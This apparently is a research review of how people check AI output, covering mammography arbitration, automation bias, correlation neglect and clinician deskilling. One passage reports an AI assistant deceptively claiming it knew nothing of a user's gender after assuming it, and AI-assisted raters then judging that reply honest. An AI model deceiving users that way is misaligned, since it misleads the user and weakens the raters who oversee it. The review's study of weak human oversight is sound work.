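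An AI can disagree with radiologists often without finding any cancers they missed. Health Imaging's *AI 'not safe' to be implemented as a solo reader* describes a trial on nearly 10,000 mammograms. The AI flagged 1,135 cases that radiologists had not, and none led to a cancer diagnosis. The 139 cases that only radiologists had flagged included eight cancers.

### Do arbiters keep the right findings?

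*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, a second paper on the trial by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025), shows that recall rates after discussion differed depending on whether a radiologist or the AI had flagged the mammogram. According to the paper's figures, as given in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, when only one radiologist had flagged a mammogram, the discussion led to a recall 14.2% of the time, and 3.4% of the women recalled had cancer. When only the AI had flagged it, 4.6% of the women were recalled, but 22% of those recalled had cancer.

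For every 1,000 flags, those from a single radiologist led to 142 recalls and about five cancers, while those from the AI alone led to 46 recalls and about ten cancers. The radiologists seem to have trusted a colleague too much and the AI too little. But the 22% covers only the AI flags that two radiologists found convincing. These may have been the clearest ones, and the rest might have included hardly any cancers. The researchers also point out that the cancers the AI flagged may be less obvious to a radiologist.

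To find out what arbiters dismiss, researchers need to know what happened to the women later. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, had this information for 45,602 women screened at two London centres. They replaced the original second reader with an AI from Google and worked out which cases would then have needed arbitration. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, arbitrated these cases as they normally would. For comparison, they did the same for the cases that the two original readers had sent to arbitration.

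Before arbitration, a human reader and the AI together flagged 44 of 136 interval cancers, while two human readers flagged 21. After arbitration, only 12 of the 44 and 8 of the 21 were still flagged. The pattern was similar for cancers found at the next screening three years later. The two arrangements found almost the same share of cancers, and replacing the second reader with AI did not detect cancers earlier.

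The arbiters overruled the AI's advice to recall 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. They also rightly overruled it for 2,307 women without cancer, and we should weigh the 93 cases against these before calling them mistakes. About one in 26 of all the overruled cases involved cancer, compared with one in five of the women who were recalled. The arbiters were therefore right to find the overruled cases less suspicious, and recalling all of these women would have meant many unnecessary tests.

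Some of the AI's correct alarms were also based on the wrong part of the mammogram. Warren and colleagues knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 women. The AI had marked the right place in 48 of them, sometimes along with several wrong places, and only wrong places in the other 36. The arbiters could often see earlier mammograms that the AI had not analysed, and a spot that has not changed for years is less worrying. But they could not see how suspicious the AI had rated each spot, because the program displayed only its markings.

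Arbitration removed so much of the AI's advantage because it sent the AI's alarms to two more human readers, who find the same cancers hard to see as the first readers did. Of the 93 cancers dismissed in arbitration, 80 were interval cancers or cancers found at the next screening, which the original screening had not detected. More generally, an arbiter who shares one side's weaknesses will tend to reject the findings that only the other side can make. A human backup would face the same problem if a second AI settled the human's disagreements with the first.

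Better information might help the arbiters. Warren and colleagues suggest showing them how confident the AI is about each marking, letting the AI compare earlier mammograms, and telling readers afterwards which of the AI's alarms turned out to be cancer. The last suggestion would give readers the record of past disagreements that Peng and colleagues recommend. Arbitration also takes time. Using the AI halved the number of initial readings but raised the number of arbitrations by 53%. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, the total saving in reading time was about 40%, counting the women whose mammograms the AI could not process.

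Screening programs can also use AI scores to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial of about 106,000 women, an AI scored mammograms from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

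*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) gives the trial's final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it, according to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026). AusDoc's headline gives this as a 12% reduction, but the difference could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Screening found 80.5% of the cancers with the AI and 73.8% without it. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial does not show what would happen if the AI cleared the low-risk ones by itself.

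## Does a person still catch the AI's errors after seeing its answer?

In many workplaces, the person who checks an AI sees its answer before deciding. Seeing a good AI's answers usually makes people more accurate on average, but it can also make them less likely to catch the AI's errors. For example, suppose an AI gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and a person judges the same cases either alone or after seeing the AI's answers.

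| | Person alone | Person who has seen the AI's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right where the AI is right | 720 of 900 | 855 of 900 |
| Right where the AI is wrong | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Right overall | 77% | 87.5% |

The person's accuracy has risen by more than ten percentage points, but they now catch only 20 of the AI's errors instead of 50. The 135 extra right answers in the first row don't help an organisation that already has the AI's answers. If it measured only overall accuracy, it would wrongly conclude that its staff had become better at catching the AI's errors.

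Automation bias, or undue deference to a machine, produces this pattern. Deferring to the AI often helps when the AI is right and does harm only when it is wrong, which is when the organisation needs its human backup.

### Two kinds of help for paid raters

Besides the unaided people described earlier, Shi and colleagues had others answer the same safety-related questions with one of two kinds of AI help.

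In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three candidate answers, each with a short justification. Raters saw them in random order and did not see how confident the AI was in each. Shi and colleagues wanted to know whether seeing alternatives would help people notice when the AI's preferred answer was wrong.

In the second, Gemini 3 Flash split each question into smaller questions and answered each one several times. Where its answers mostly agreed, it filled in the result as a suggestion the rater could change. It left the other smaller questions to the rater.

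The table shows the results for committees of three raters. The error correlations (φ) and the figures for questions the AI got right were calculated from the published percentages.

| Help | AI compared | Right overall | Right where the AI was right | Right where the AI was wrong | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sonnet | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% | 0.39 |
| Candidate answers | Sonnet | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% | 0.62 |
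| None | Gemini | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% | 0.41 |
| Smaller questions | Gemini | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% | 0.68 |

After people saw Sonnet's candidate answers, overall accuracy hardly changed, but they corrected far fewer of Sonnet's errors. Their own errors overlapped with Sonnet's about as much as Gemini's errors did. A perfect rule for choosing between a person's answer and Sonnet's would have been right 78% of the time with unaided people, but only about 72% with people who had seen Sonnet's answers.

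Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between conditions do not prove that the help caused the differences. They ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning raters at random. But if the assisted raters had just been less able, they should have done worse whether the AI was right or wrong, and they did better where it was right.

Another problem is that the table compares people with the AI's separate answers, not with the advice they saw. On two of the eight datasets, the AI could search the web when answering alone but not when helping raters, so its advice may have been worse than its answers. Those two datasets contain over a quarter of Sonnet's errors, but even if the assisted raters had corrected none of those errors, that would explain only about 12 points of the 16-point fall.

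Showing raters alternative answers did little to stop them deferring to Sonnet. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its candidates was right, raters who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time on whether a message was deceptive, and 16% of the time on which reply a user had preferred. With the other kind of help, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller answers on questions about different cultures, so people mostly reviewed its work.

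One of the deception questions shows how AI assistance can lead raters away from the correct answer. A user asked an AI assistant which statement about eating disorders matched their demographic group, and the assistant gave an answer that assumed the user was male. When the user then asked about their own gender, the assistant said it had no information about that. All three unaided raters recognised this as deceptive. Sonnet put the chance that the reply was honest at 95%, but listed the correct reading as an alternative. The assisted raters did not see the 95% figure, and two of the three called the reply honest.

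Help can also cause errors that the AI itself would not make. One question asked for a Danish film director, identified by birth dates. Gemini's own answer was correct, but the raters saw only its smaller questions, with different facts filled in for each person. All three raters chose the wrong director, and each chose a different one. Shi and colleagues took both examples from a ranking of the largest effects, so neither is typical.

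Accuracy also fell on a task where people had been especially useful, recognizing unsafe plans for a household robot. Unaided committees judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans correctly. This fell to 81.2% when they were given candidate answers and 84.9% when they were given smaller questions, although accuracy on safe plans rose.

A rule for choosing between the person's answer and the AI's does not undo this damage. Shi and colleagues tried using the answer of whichever was more confident, the AI or an individual rater. That was already the AI on most questions, so the raters' improvement where the AI was right made little difference. Where the AI was wrong, the combined answers were right 7.2 percentage points less often with raters who had seen candidate answers than with unaided raters. With the smaller questions, the drop was 1.7 points, which could be due to chance.

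### When the AI is unsure

An organisation could ask for human help only when the AI has little confidence in its answer. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this with GPT-5-mini and people recruited online. They selected the questions the model was least confident about and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation.

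On 122 such test questions, people were right 28.4% of the time alone and 38.3% with the two answers, slightly more than the AI alone (37.7%). They improved mainly by adopting the AI's correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

Xu and colleagues interpret this difference as overreliance. Their evidence is weaker than that in the later study by Shi and colleagues, because people in Xu's study did not become less accurate where the AI was wrong. However, their accuracy on these hard questions was low to begin with, so they had few correct answers to lose. Xu and colleagues also noticed that people tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. Shi and colleagues shuffled the order of the suggestions, and their raters still rarely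 found the right alternative.

### Prompts on mammograms

Paid raters have little reason to trust their own judgement on unfamiliar tasks. Experts might be better at resisting the AI's errors, and radiologists have worked with software prompts for more than twenty years.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, studied software that only marks suspicious areas, the same type as in Strigini and colleagues' model. They chose 60 sets of mammograms, 30 of which showed cancer, and deliberately included 20 cancers that the software had missed. Twenty professional readers judged the cases with the software's marks, and 19 others judged them without the marks.

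| How the software had handled the cancer | Readers with marks who found it | Readers without marks who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked it correctly (10 cancers) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places (11 cancers) | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing (9 cancers) | 21% | 46% |

Of the 20 cancers that the software missed, readers who saw its output found about 39%, and readers who didn't found about 57%. The difference was largest on mammograms with no marks at all. Some of these cancers may have been impossible to see, but when Alberdi and colleagues excluded six such cases, readers still found 33% of unmarked cancers with the software's output and 54% without it.

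Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations. Readers may have searched unmarked mammograms less carefully, or they may have noticed something doubtful and taken the missing mark as reassurance. The second response may have been reasonable, because the software marked most healthy women's mammograms, which made an unmarked one somewhat reassuring. But the readers had learned to trust the software in an earlier trial, where it missed far fewer cancers, and nobody told them that this set of mammograms was different. Only ten readers returned a questionnaire afterwards, and four of them thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before.

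The two groups contained different readers, and Alberdi and colleagues could not assign them at random because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's poor results. The readers with marks were also somewhat more reluctant to raise an alarm. They cleared 90% of the healthy women, while the others cleared 86%, though this difference could be due to chance. A lack of qualifications probably doesn't explain the poor results, since the group with marks included twelve radiologists and the other group only six.

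The earlier trial avoids the problem of comparing different people, because its fifty readers each judged the same 180 cases with and without the software. On average, the software made no significant difference to how many cancers they found or how many false alarms they raised. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) re-analysed the data to see whether opposite effects had cancelled out in the average.

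A reader's skill was the share of women with cancer whom the reader called back for tests minus the share of healthy women called back, both without the software. A cancer's difficulty was the share of readers who missed it without the software. With the software, the 44 weaker readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, but the six strongest readers found 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder ones.

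The software was good at finding the same cancers as people, correctly marking 37 of the 45 easier ones but only four of the 15 harder ones. It could therefore remind weaker readers of cancers they had overlooked. But on the harder cases it mostly gave the best readers, whom an organisation would most want as a backup, a reason to doubt themselves.

This result needs confirmation. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines after looking at the data, and the large fall comes from six readers and 15 cancers. Some readers may also have ranked among the best partly because they were lucky in their unaided readings, and they would then have done worse the second time even without the software. Povyakalo and colleagues think this had little influence. Without the software, the six found 40% of the harder cancers and the other readers 29%. With it, the six found about 26%, so they lost their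 whole advantage. They would probably have lost only part of it through luck alone.

### Doctors given wrong answers

Newer systems suggest a diagnosis as well as a place to look, which gives a doctor more to defer to. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this by having radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The radiologists used BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks.

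*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The suggestions they saw were all correct for the first ten, to establish trust, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
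| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was correct, experience hardly affected radiologists' accuracy. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but were still wrong more than half the time. A hospital that tested its radiologists only alongside a reliable AI would not notice this difference between experienced and inexperienced staff.

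The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones, not with reading without AI, so part of each gap comes from the benefit of good advice. The AI was simulated and gave wrong suggestions far more often than a hospital would tolerate. But a lower error rate might not make doctors more alert, since they would have fewer reasons to distrust the AI.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine doctors checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels), once with AI findings and once without. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced doctors judged the scan completely normal in 23% of readings, down from 63% without AI. For moderately experienced doctors, the share fell from 60% to 47%, while for very experienced doctors it stayed at 63%. Each group had only 30 readings per condition, so the study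 cannot show that experts are immune, but like the mammography experiment, it suggests that experience helps.

Both experiments' results differ from Povyakalo and colleagues' finding that prompts hurt the strongest readers most, but they may be compatible with it. An expert can recognise and dismiss an obvious false alarm on a scan. When the software leaves a hard cancer unmarked, though, the expert has only a faint suspicion to weigh against the lack of a prompt. Weaker readers would have missed many of those cancers anyway, so the lack of a prompt hurt them less.

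Similar effects appear outside radiology. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice made diagnoses significantly less accurate than they were without AI. The review also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify, and that the AI's explanations do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. The hardest answers to verify are also those for which an organisation has no cheaper check than an expert.

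A person who gives a wrong answer after seeing the AI's wrong answer may have deferred to it, or the case may simply be hard. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a study of trainee doctors reading breast images, therefore counts a response as automation bias only if it matches the AI's particular mistake. Even a match can be a coincidence if the mistake is one people naturally make. To tell whether the AI influenced the answer, researchers also need to know how often people make that mistake without seeing the AI's answer.

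In the seven clinical studies described earlier, clinicians recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they usually kept their answer, perhaps because they had already committed to it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also misuse an AI's answer without deferring to it. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of patients who have it and 1% of those who do not. If the doctor flags a patient and the AI's answer is not available, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If the AI flags the patient too, and its errors are independent of the doctor's, the chance rises to 83%.

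*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show how valuable a second opinion can be. But if the AI reads the same scan the same way as the doctor and always flags the same patients, its agreement adds no information and the chance remains 6.5%. A doctor who believes it is 83% is treating two opinions as independent when they rest on shared evidence, a mistake called *correlation neglect*. Amin and colleagues cite experiments in which people do this, including one with radiologists.

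Automation bias makes people abandon right answers. People can also become too sure of an answer because the AI gave the same one, which is called correlation neglect. Someone who takes the AI's agreement as confirmation is less likely to order the extra test that would show that both are wrong.

Amin and colleagues built a mathematical model to work out when correlation neglect outweighs the benefit of the AI's information. In the model, a person and an AI each estimate an unknown quantity by averaging the many small pieces of evidence they have. The overlap, λ (lambda), is the share of the AI's pieces that the person already has. It differs from φ, which measures shared errors.

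The person knows how precise both estimates are and weights them accordingly, but wrongly treats them as independent. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H that of the person's evidence and τ_A that of the AI's, where precision means one divided by the variance. The average squared errors are then:

person alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H)

AI alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_A)

person with AI: 1 / T + 2λτ_A / T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

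The first term in the last formula is the error the person would have if all the evidence really were separate. The second is the penalty for overlap, which is zero when λ is zero. Comparing the three errors gives three regimes:

- **Low overlap (λ below ½).** Even a weak AI improves the person's decisions. The person with the AI does better than either alone until the AI becomes strong enough to do best by itself.
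- **Intermediate overlap.** A weak AI makes the person worse, so the person should work alone. A stronger AI helps, and a very strong one does best by itself.
- **High overlap.** The person with the AI is never the best choice. Whichever of the two is more precise should decide alone.

The boundary between intermediate and high overlap is ½ + τ_H / (2(τ₀ + τ_H)), where τ_H is the precision of the person's evidence and τ₀ is the precision of the prior knowledge. If the two are equally precise, the boundary is 0.75.

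As an example of intermediate overlap, suppose a doctor has 60 pieces of evidence and prior knowledge worth another 60. An AI has 30 pieces, 20 of which the doctor already has, so λ is ⅔. If the doctor combined the two estimates correctly, the AI would reduce the average squared error by about 3%. If the doctor neglected the correlation between them, the error would instead rise by about 1%. With the same proportion of overlap, the AI would need more than 40 pieces of evidence to help a doctor who neglects the correlation.

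An informative AI can therefore make decisions worse. This could never happen to someone who combined the evidence correctly, because they would weight the AI's answer only for the new information it added. The harm in this example is small, but it grows as more of the AI's evidence overlaps with the doctor's. If the doctor already had 27 of the AI's 30 pieces of evidence, the error would rise by about 9%.

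In all three regimes, a sufficiently strong AI does better without the person. This result assumes the person never learns to allow for evidence they share with the AI. Someone who did would improve on the AI, however strong it was, as long as they had some evidence it lacked. The model also leaves out every other bias, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring λ in real work to future research.

They argue that λ stays roughly constant if an AI improves by drawing more evidence from the same kinds of source, but falls if the AI gets evidence that the person does not have. A doctor who examines the patient as well as the scan has more evidence than the AI, but this extra evidence does not change λ, and the doctor still counts the scan twice unless they allow for the overlap.

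## Do people go on making the AI's errors when working alone?

If seeing an AI's answer makes people miss its errors, an organisation could hide the answer and have its experts judge cases alone. This restores an independent check only if working with the AI has not changed how they judge. They may have become a worse backup, either because they have lost skill (deskilling) or because their errors have become more like the AI's.

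In the formula for the joint failure rate, deskilling raises the person's error rate, q, and convergence raises the error correlation, φ. The table shows three ways the person in the earlier example might change, assuming the AI errs on 5% of cases.

| | Person's error rate | φ | Both wrong | Share of the AI's errors the person gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before working with the AI | 10% | 0.4 | 3.1% | 38% |
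| Deskilling | 15% | 0.4 | 3.9% | 23% |
| Convergence | 10% | 0.51 | 3.8% | 23% |
| Convergence with better accuracy | 5% | 0.75 | 3.8% | 24% |

All three changes do about the same damage, but a test of average skill would detect only the deskilling. Scores would stay the same in the third row and rise in the fourth, where the person has learned a lot from the AI, including its mistakes.

Deskilling would do much less harm if the errors it added were random, like a tired person's lapses, because the person would still be right in 36% of the cases the AI gets wrong.

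### An invented disease

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested whether people repeat an AI's errors once they are working without it. Participants saw squares of dark and light cells, described as patients' tissue samples, and judged whether each patient had a fictitious disease. For half the participants, a sample with more dark cells than light meant disease, and for the other half it meant health. All participants practised their rule first.

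Some participants then saw a label above each sample, "positive" or "negative", which supposedly came from an AI. In the first two experiments, the label was right for 50 of 60 samples. It was wrong for the other ten, which all had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. In the second and third experiments, participants also classified samples after the AI had been switched off. The table shows how often they got the 40/60 samples wrong.

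| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | With AI (85 people) | 22% with AI | none |
| 1 | Without AI (84) | 7% alone | none |
| 2 | AI first (100) | 35% with AI | 18% alone |
| 2 | Never had AI (99) | 6% alone | 5% alone |
| 3 | AI first (98) | 37% with AI | 33% alone |
| 3 | AI second (99) | 7% alone | 37% with AI |

No group's error rate exceeded 5% on the other samples that had a correct answer. The participants could do the task, and their extra errors were almost entirely where the AI had gone wrong.

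The second experiment shows how an average can hide this. In the unassisted phase, people who had worked with the AI classified about 94% of the clear-cut samples correctly, compared with 98% for people who had never had it. That looks like a slight loss of skill. But if the AI had still been running and making its usual error, φ between its errors and people's would have been about 0.3 for those who had worked with it and 0.1 for the others. (These figures are calculated from the published error rates.)

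Contrary to Vicente and Matute's expectation, people who first did the task alone were no better at resisting the AI's bad advice. Their error rate rose from 7% to 37% once the labels appeared, as high as that of people who had the labels from the start. In this experiment, 81% of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's recommendations.

People may have repeated the AI's errors because they were slow to resume examining the samples themselves, or because they had learned a different rule. Results from samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no correct answer, give some support to the second explanation. People who had worked with the AI classified these samples in the direction of its bias 58% of the time in the second experiment and 74% in the third, compared with 43% and 53% for the other groups. Those who had worked with the AI may have shifted the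 point at which they called a sample positive or negative.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found a similar pattern among students. Those who had received no information about the AI's reliability made errors on 29% of the 40/60 samples with the AI and on 19% when they worked alone afterwards. Students warned about its errors did better. The uninformed students estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, so a belief that it was infallible does not explain why they followed it. This experiment had no group that worked without AI throughout, so the 19% is less informative than the comparisons in the 2023 study.

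Vicente and Matute describe the influence as long-term, but they tested people straight after the AI phase, on 25 or 40 samples. The procedure they describe also includes no feedback during the main task, whereas a doctor sometimes learns from a biopsy or a later visit that a diagnosis was wrong, which might correct a bad habit.

### A slight bias that grows

The researchers in those experiments invented the AI's error, but Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, started with a bias that people already had. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sadder and half were happier, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

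Glickman and Sharot trained a neural network on these answers, and it called 65% of new sets sad. The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were unreliable. When they trained it on correct answers altered to give the same 3-point tilt towards "sad", its bias was also 3 points. When they trained it on random answers with that tilt, it called every set sad. If the training answers contain no other pattern, a network matches them best by always giving the more common answer.

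A new group of 50 people then judged 300 sets of faces. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could then change theirs. Glickman and Sharot looked at the answers people gave to each set before seeing the network's. To test whether it mattered that the partner was an AI, they ran three other versions with 50 people each. In some, people saw answers from other humans, and in some, they were misinformed about whether the answers came from humans or an AI.

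| Actual partner | What people were told | First answers that were "more sad" |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | rose from 50.7% to 61.4% |
| AI | Human | rose from 50.5% to 55.3% |
| Human | AI | rose from 49.0% to 54.6% |
| Human | Human | 51.5% on average, with no significant rise |

People picked up more bias from the AI than from a human partner, partly because the AI's answers were more biased and partly because they believed it was an AI. When a partner disagreed with them, they changed their answer 33% of the time if they knew the partner was an AI, but only 11% of the time if they knew it was a human.

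People can learn good judgement from an algorithm in the same way. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. Their average error was 15.0 percentage points alone and 13.5 while working with an algorithm that was always correct. When the algorithm overestimated by about 25 points, their own estimates drifted upwards by about 2 points. They gave each estimate before seeing the algorithm's answer, so they could not have copied it. They believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally large.

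A deployed AI is usually right in most cases and consistently wrong in a few. Someone who learns from it could become more accurate overall while adopting its mistakes, as in the last row of the first table. None of these experiments shows both effects together. Vicente and Matute's participants could already do the task almost perfectly, so they had little room to improve. Glickman and Sharot tested the accurate and biased algorithms separately.

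In the face and dot experiments, people also kept seeing the AI's answers between their own. In another experiment, Glickman and Sharot tested people after they had seen the AI's output, which was a set of pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion. White men appeared in 85% of the pictures. Participants then looked at photographs of different people and chose who was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked White men more often than they had before seeing the AI's pictures. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase.

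### A nurse who learned to predict a model

An example from The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto suggests that a clinician can learn from a model without meaning to. Nurse practitioner Mandy Rickard runs a clinic for children with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney sometimes caused by a blockage, and oversaw an AI model that predicts from ultrasound images how serious the condition is. Over time, she found that she could anticipate how the model would classify an image.

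According to the SickKids hospital's own account, *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, the share of children one clinician sent for invasive nuclear scans fell from 80% to 58% over three years. Kwong and colleagues, who published the case in *NEJM AI*, call the effect *induced belief revision*. They think it can come from seeing a model's inputs and outputs, or simply from collecting and labelling the data for it.

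The model was then in a silent trial, in which researchers record its predictions on real patients without using them in care. Such trials are meant to leave clinicians' judgement unaffected. *The silent trial* describes a trial of a hydronephrosis model in which a separate research team recorded the predictions and the clinical team could not see them. That separation is impossible when the person treating the patients also works on the model.

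The hospital attributes the change to Rickard's exposure to the model, but one person's record is not enough to rule out that three more years of experience caused it. The lower referral rate also does not show whether her remaining errors had become more like the model's. To find that out, researchers would need to know which blockages she and the model each missed.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

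The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI programs mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a program in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the program was on, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

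The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before they started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

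The main objection is that the AI was not the only thing that changed between the two periods the study compares. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand also had the largest falls, as one would expect if those high rates were partly luck.

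Even on days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with the original 28.4%, although that difference could be due to chance. The doctors may have been searching less carefully even with the AI's help. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, in which case part of the fall on days without AI was not due to a loss of skill.

Even if the effect is real, doctors with decades of practice are unlikely to have lost their ability in three months. They may instead have become less attentive. Budzyń and colleagues favour this explanation and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI. In a published response, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who can rely on a tool for one part of a task practise that part less and attend more to the others. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail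 to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

Two other studies found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

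| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did no better or worse after using the AI than before. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). In Poland the figure was 0.69, which is below that interval, so the Norwegian results are hard to reconcile with a lasting decline as large as Poland's.

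Two differences between the studies might explain this. The Norwegian doctors did their final colonoscopies when they no longer had the AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using the AI. The Norwegian study also counted only polyps of at least 5 mm. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change, so if the doctors there really did get worse at finding growths, they may have mainly missed less advanced ones, some of which would have been too small to count in the Norwegian study.

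In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Adenoma detection did not decline in the rooms without AI. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI arrived improved, though over three years they could have improved for other reasons.

A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggests a different problem, that the AI may distract doctors with tiny growths. Doctors in the rooms without AI found more of the larger adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The researchers had matched the two groups of patients but not assigned them at random, so unrecorded differences between the patients might also explain this. If the letter is right, the usual measure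 of skill can stay the same or improve while doctors miss more large adenomas and invasive cancers.

Lasting deskilling in colonoscopy looks unproven from these studies, which also provide little evidence on convergence. All three measured in how many patients the doctor found a growth, not whether the growths doctors missed were the ones the AI would have missed. Sessile serrated lesions, a type of polyp that can also lead to cancer, would be a good test of convergence. In another response to the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov argue that AI has helped doctors less in finding these lesions than in finding adenomas. If doctors got used to looking for what the AI marks, they might start to overlook serrated lesions when working alone. Budzyń and colleagues did not count serrated lesions in their detection rate, but agree that any effect could be larger for these lesions.

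### Learning with AI from the start

Experienced doctors trained before the AI was available, but trainees who learn with it may never develop a way of searching that doesn't depend on it. Levartovsky and Kopylov warn that trainees could learn to wait for the AI's markings instead of searching the bowel systematically. They call for studies that follow young doctors over time.

The less experienced doctors in Norway are the closest available evidence, but each had already done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies without AI. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, too few to show how their skills had changed. The doctors also gained experience during the study, with an average of 17 months between the first and last phases. That experience could have hidden a loss of skill or been mistaken for a benefit of the AI.

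No study seems to have followed doctors who used AI from their first colonoscopy and then tested them without it. Such a study would need a comparison group that trained without AI, because the AI-trained doctors would have no earlier record of working unaided. It would also have to look at the kinds of error they make, because a trainee taught by a good AI might pass an ordinary examination and still miss the same cases the AI misses.

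Vicente and Matute's experiments may be more relevant to trainees than to experts, because the participants had learned the rule only minutes before they saw the AI's labels and had little experience to check them against. But their explicit rule was enough to classify every clear-cut sample. A trainee learning to recognise a faint tumour has no such rule and may depend more on the AI's examples.

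### Following the same experts

Professional training does not guarantee that experts will resist an AI's errors, though they might be harder to mislead than novices. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians received an AI's classification of patients by how sensitive they were to a treatment. The classification was wrong, and the recoveries the physicians saw showed that the treatment worked equally well for both types of patient. Even so, they gave it more often to the patients classified as highly sensitive and judged it more effective for them. The same happened in a second experiment, in which the treatment did not work for anyone. Most of the physicians did not use the evidence they saw to correct the AI's classification.

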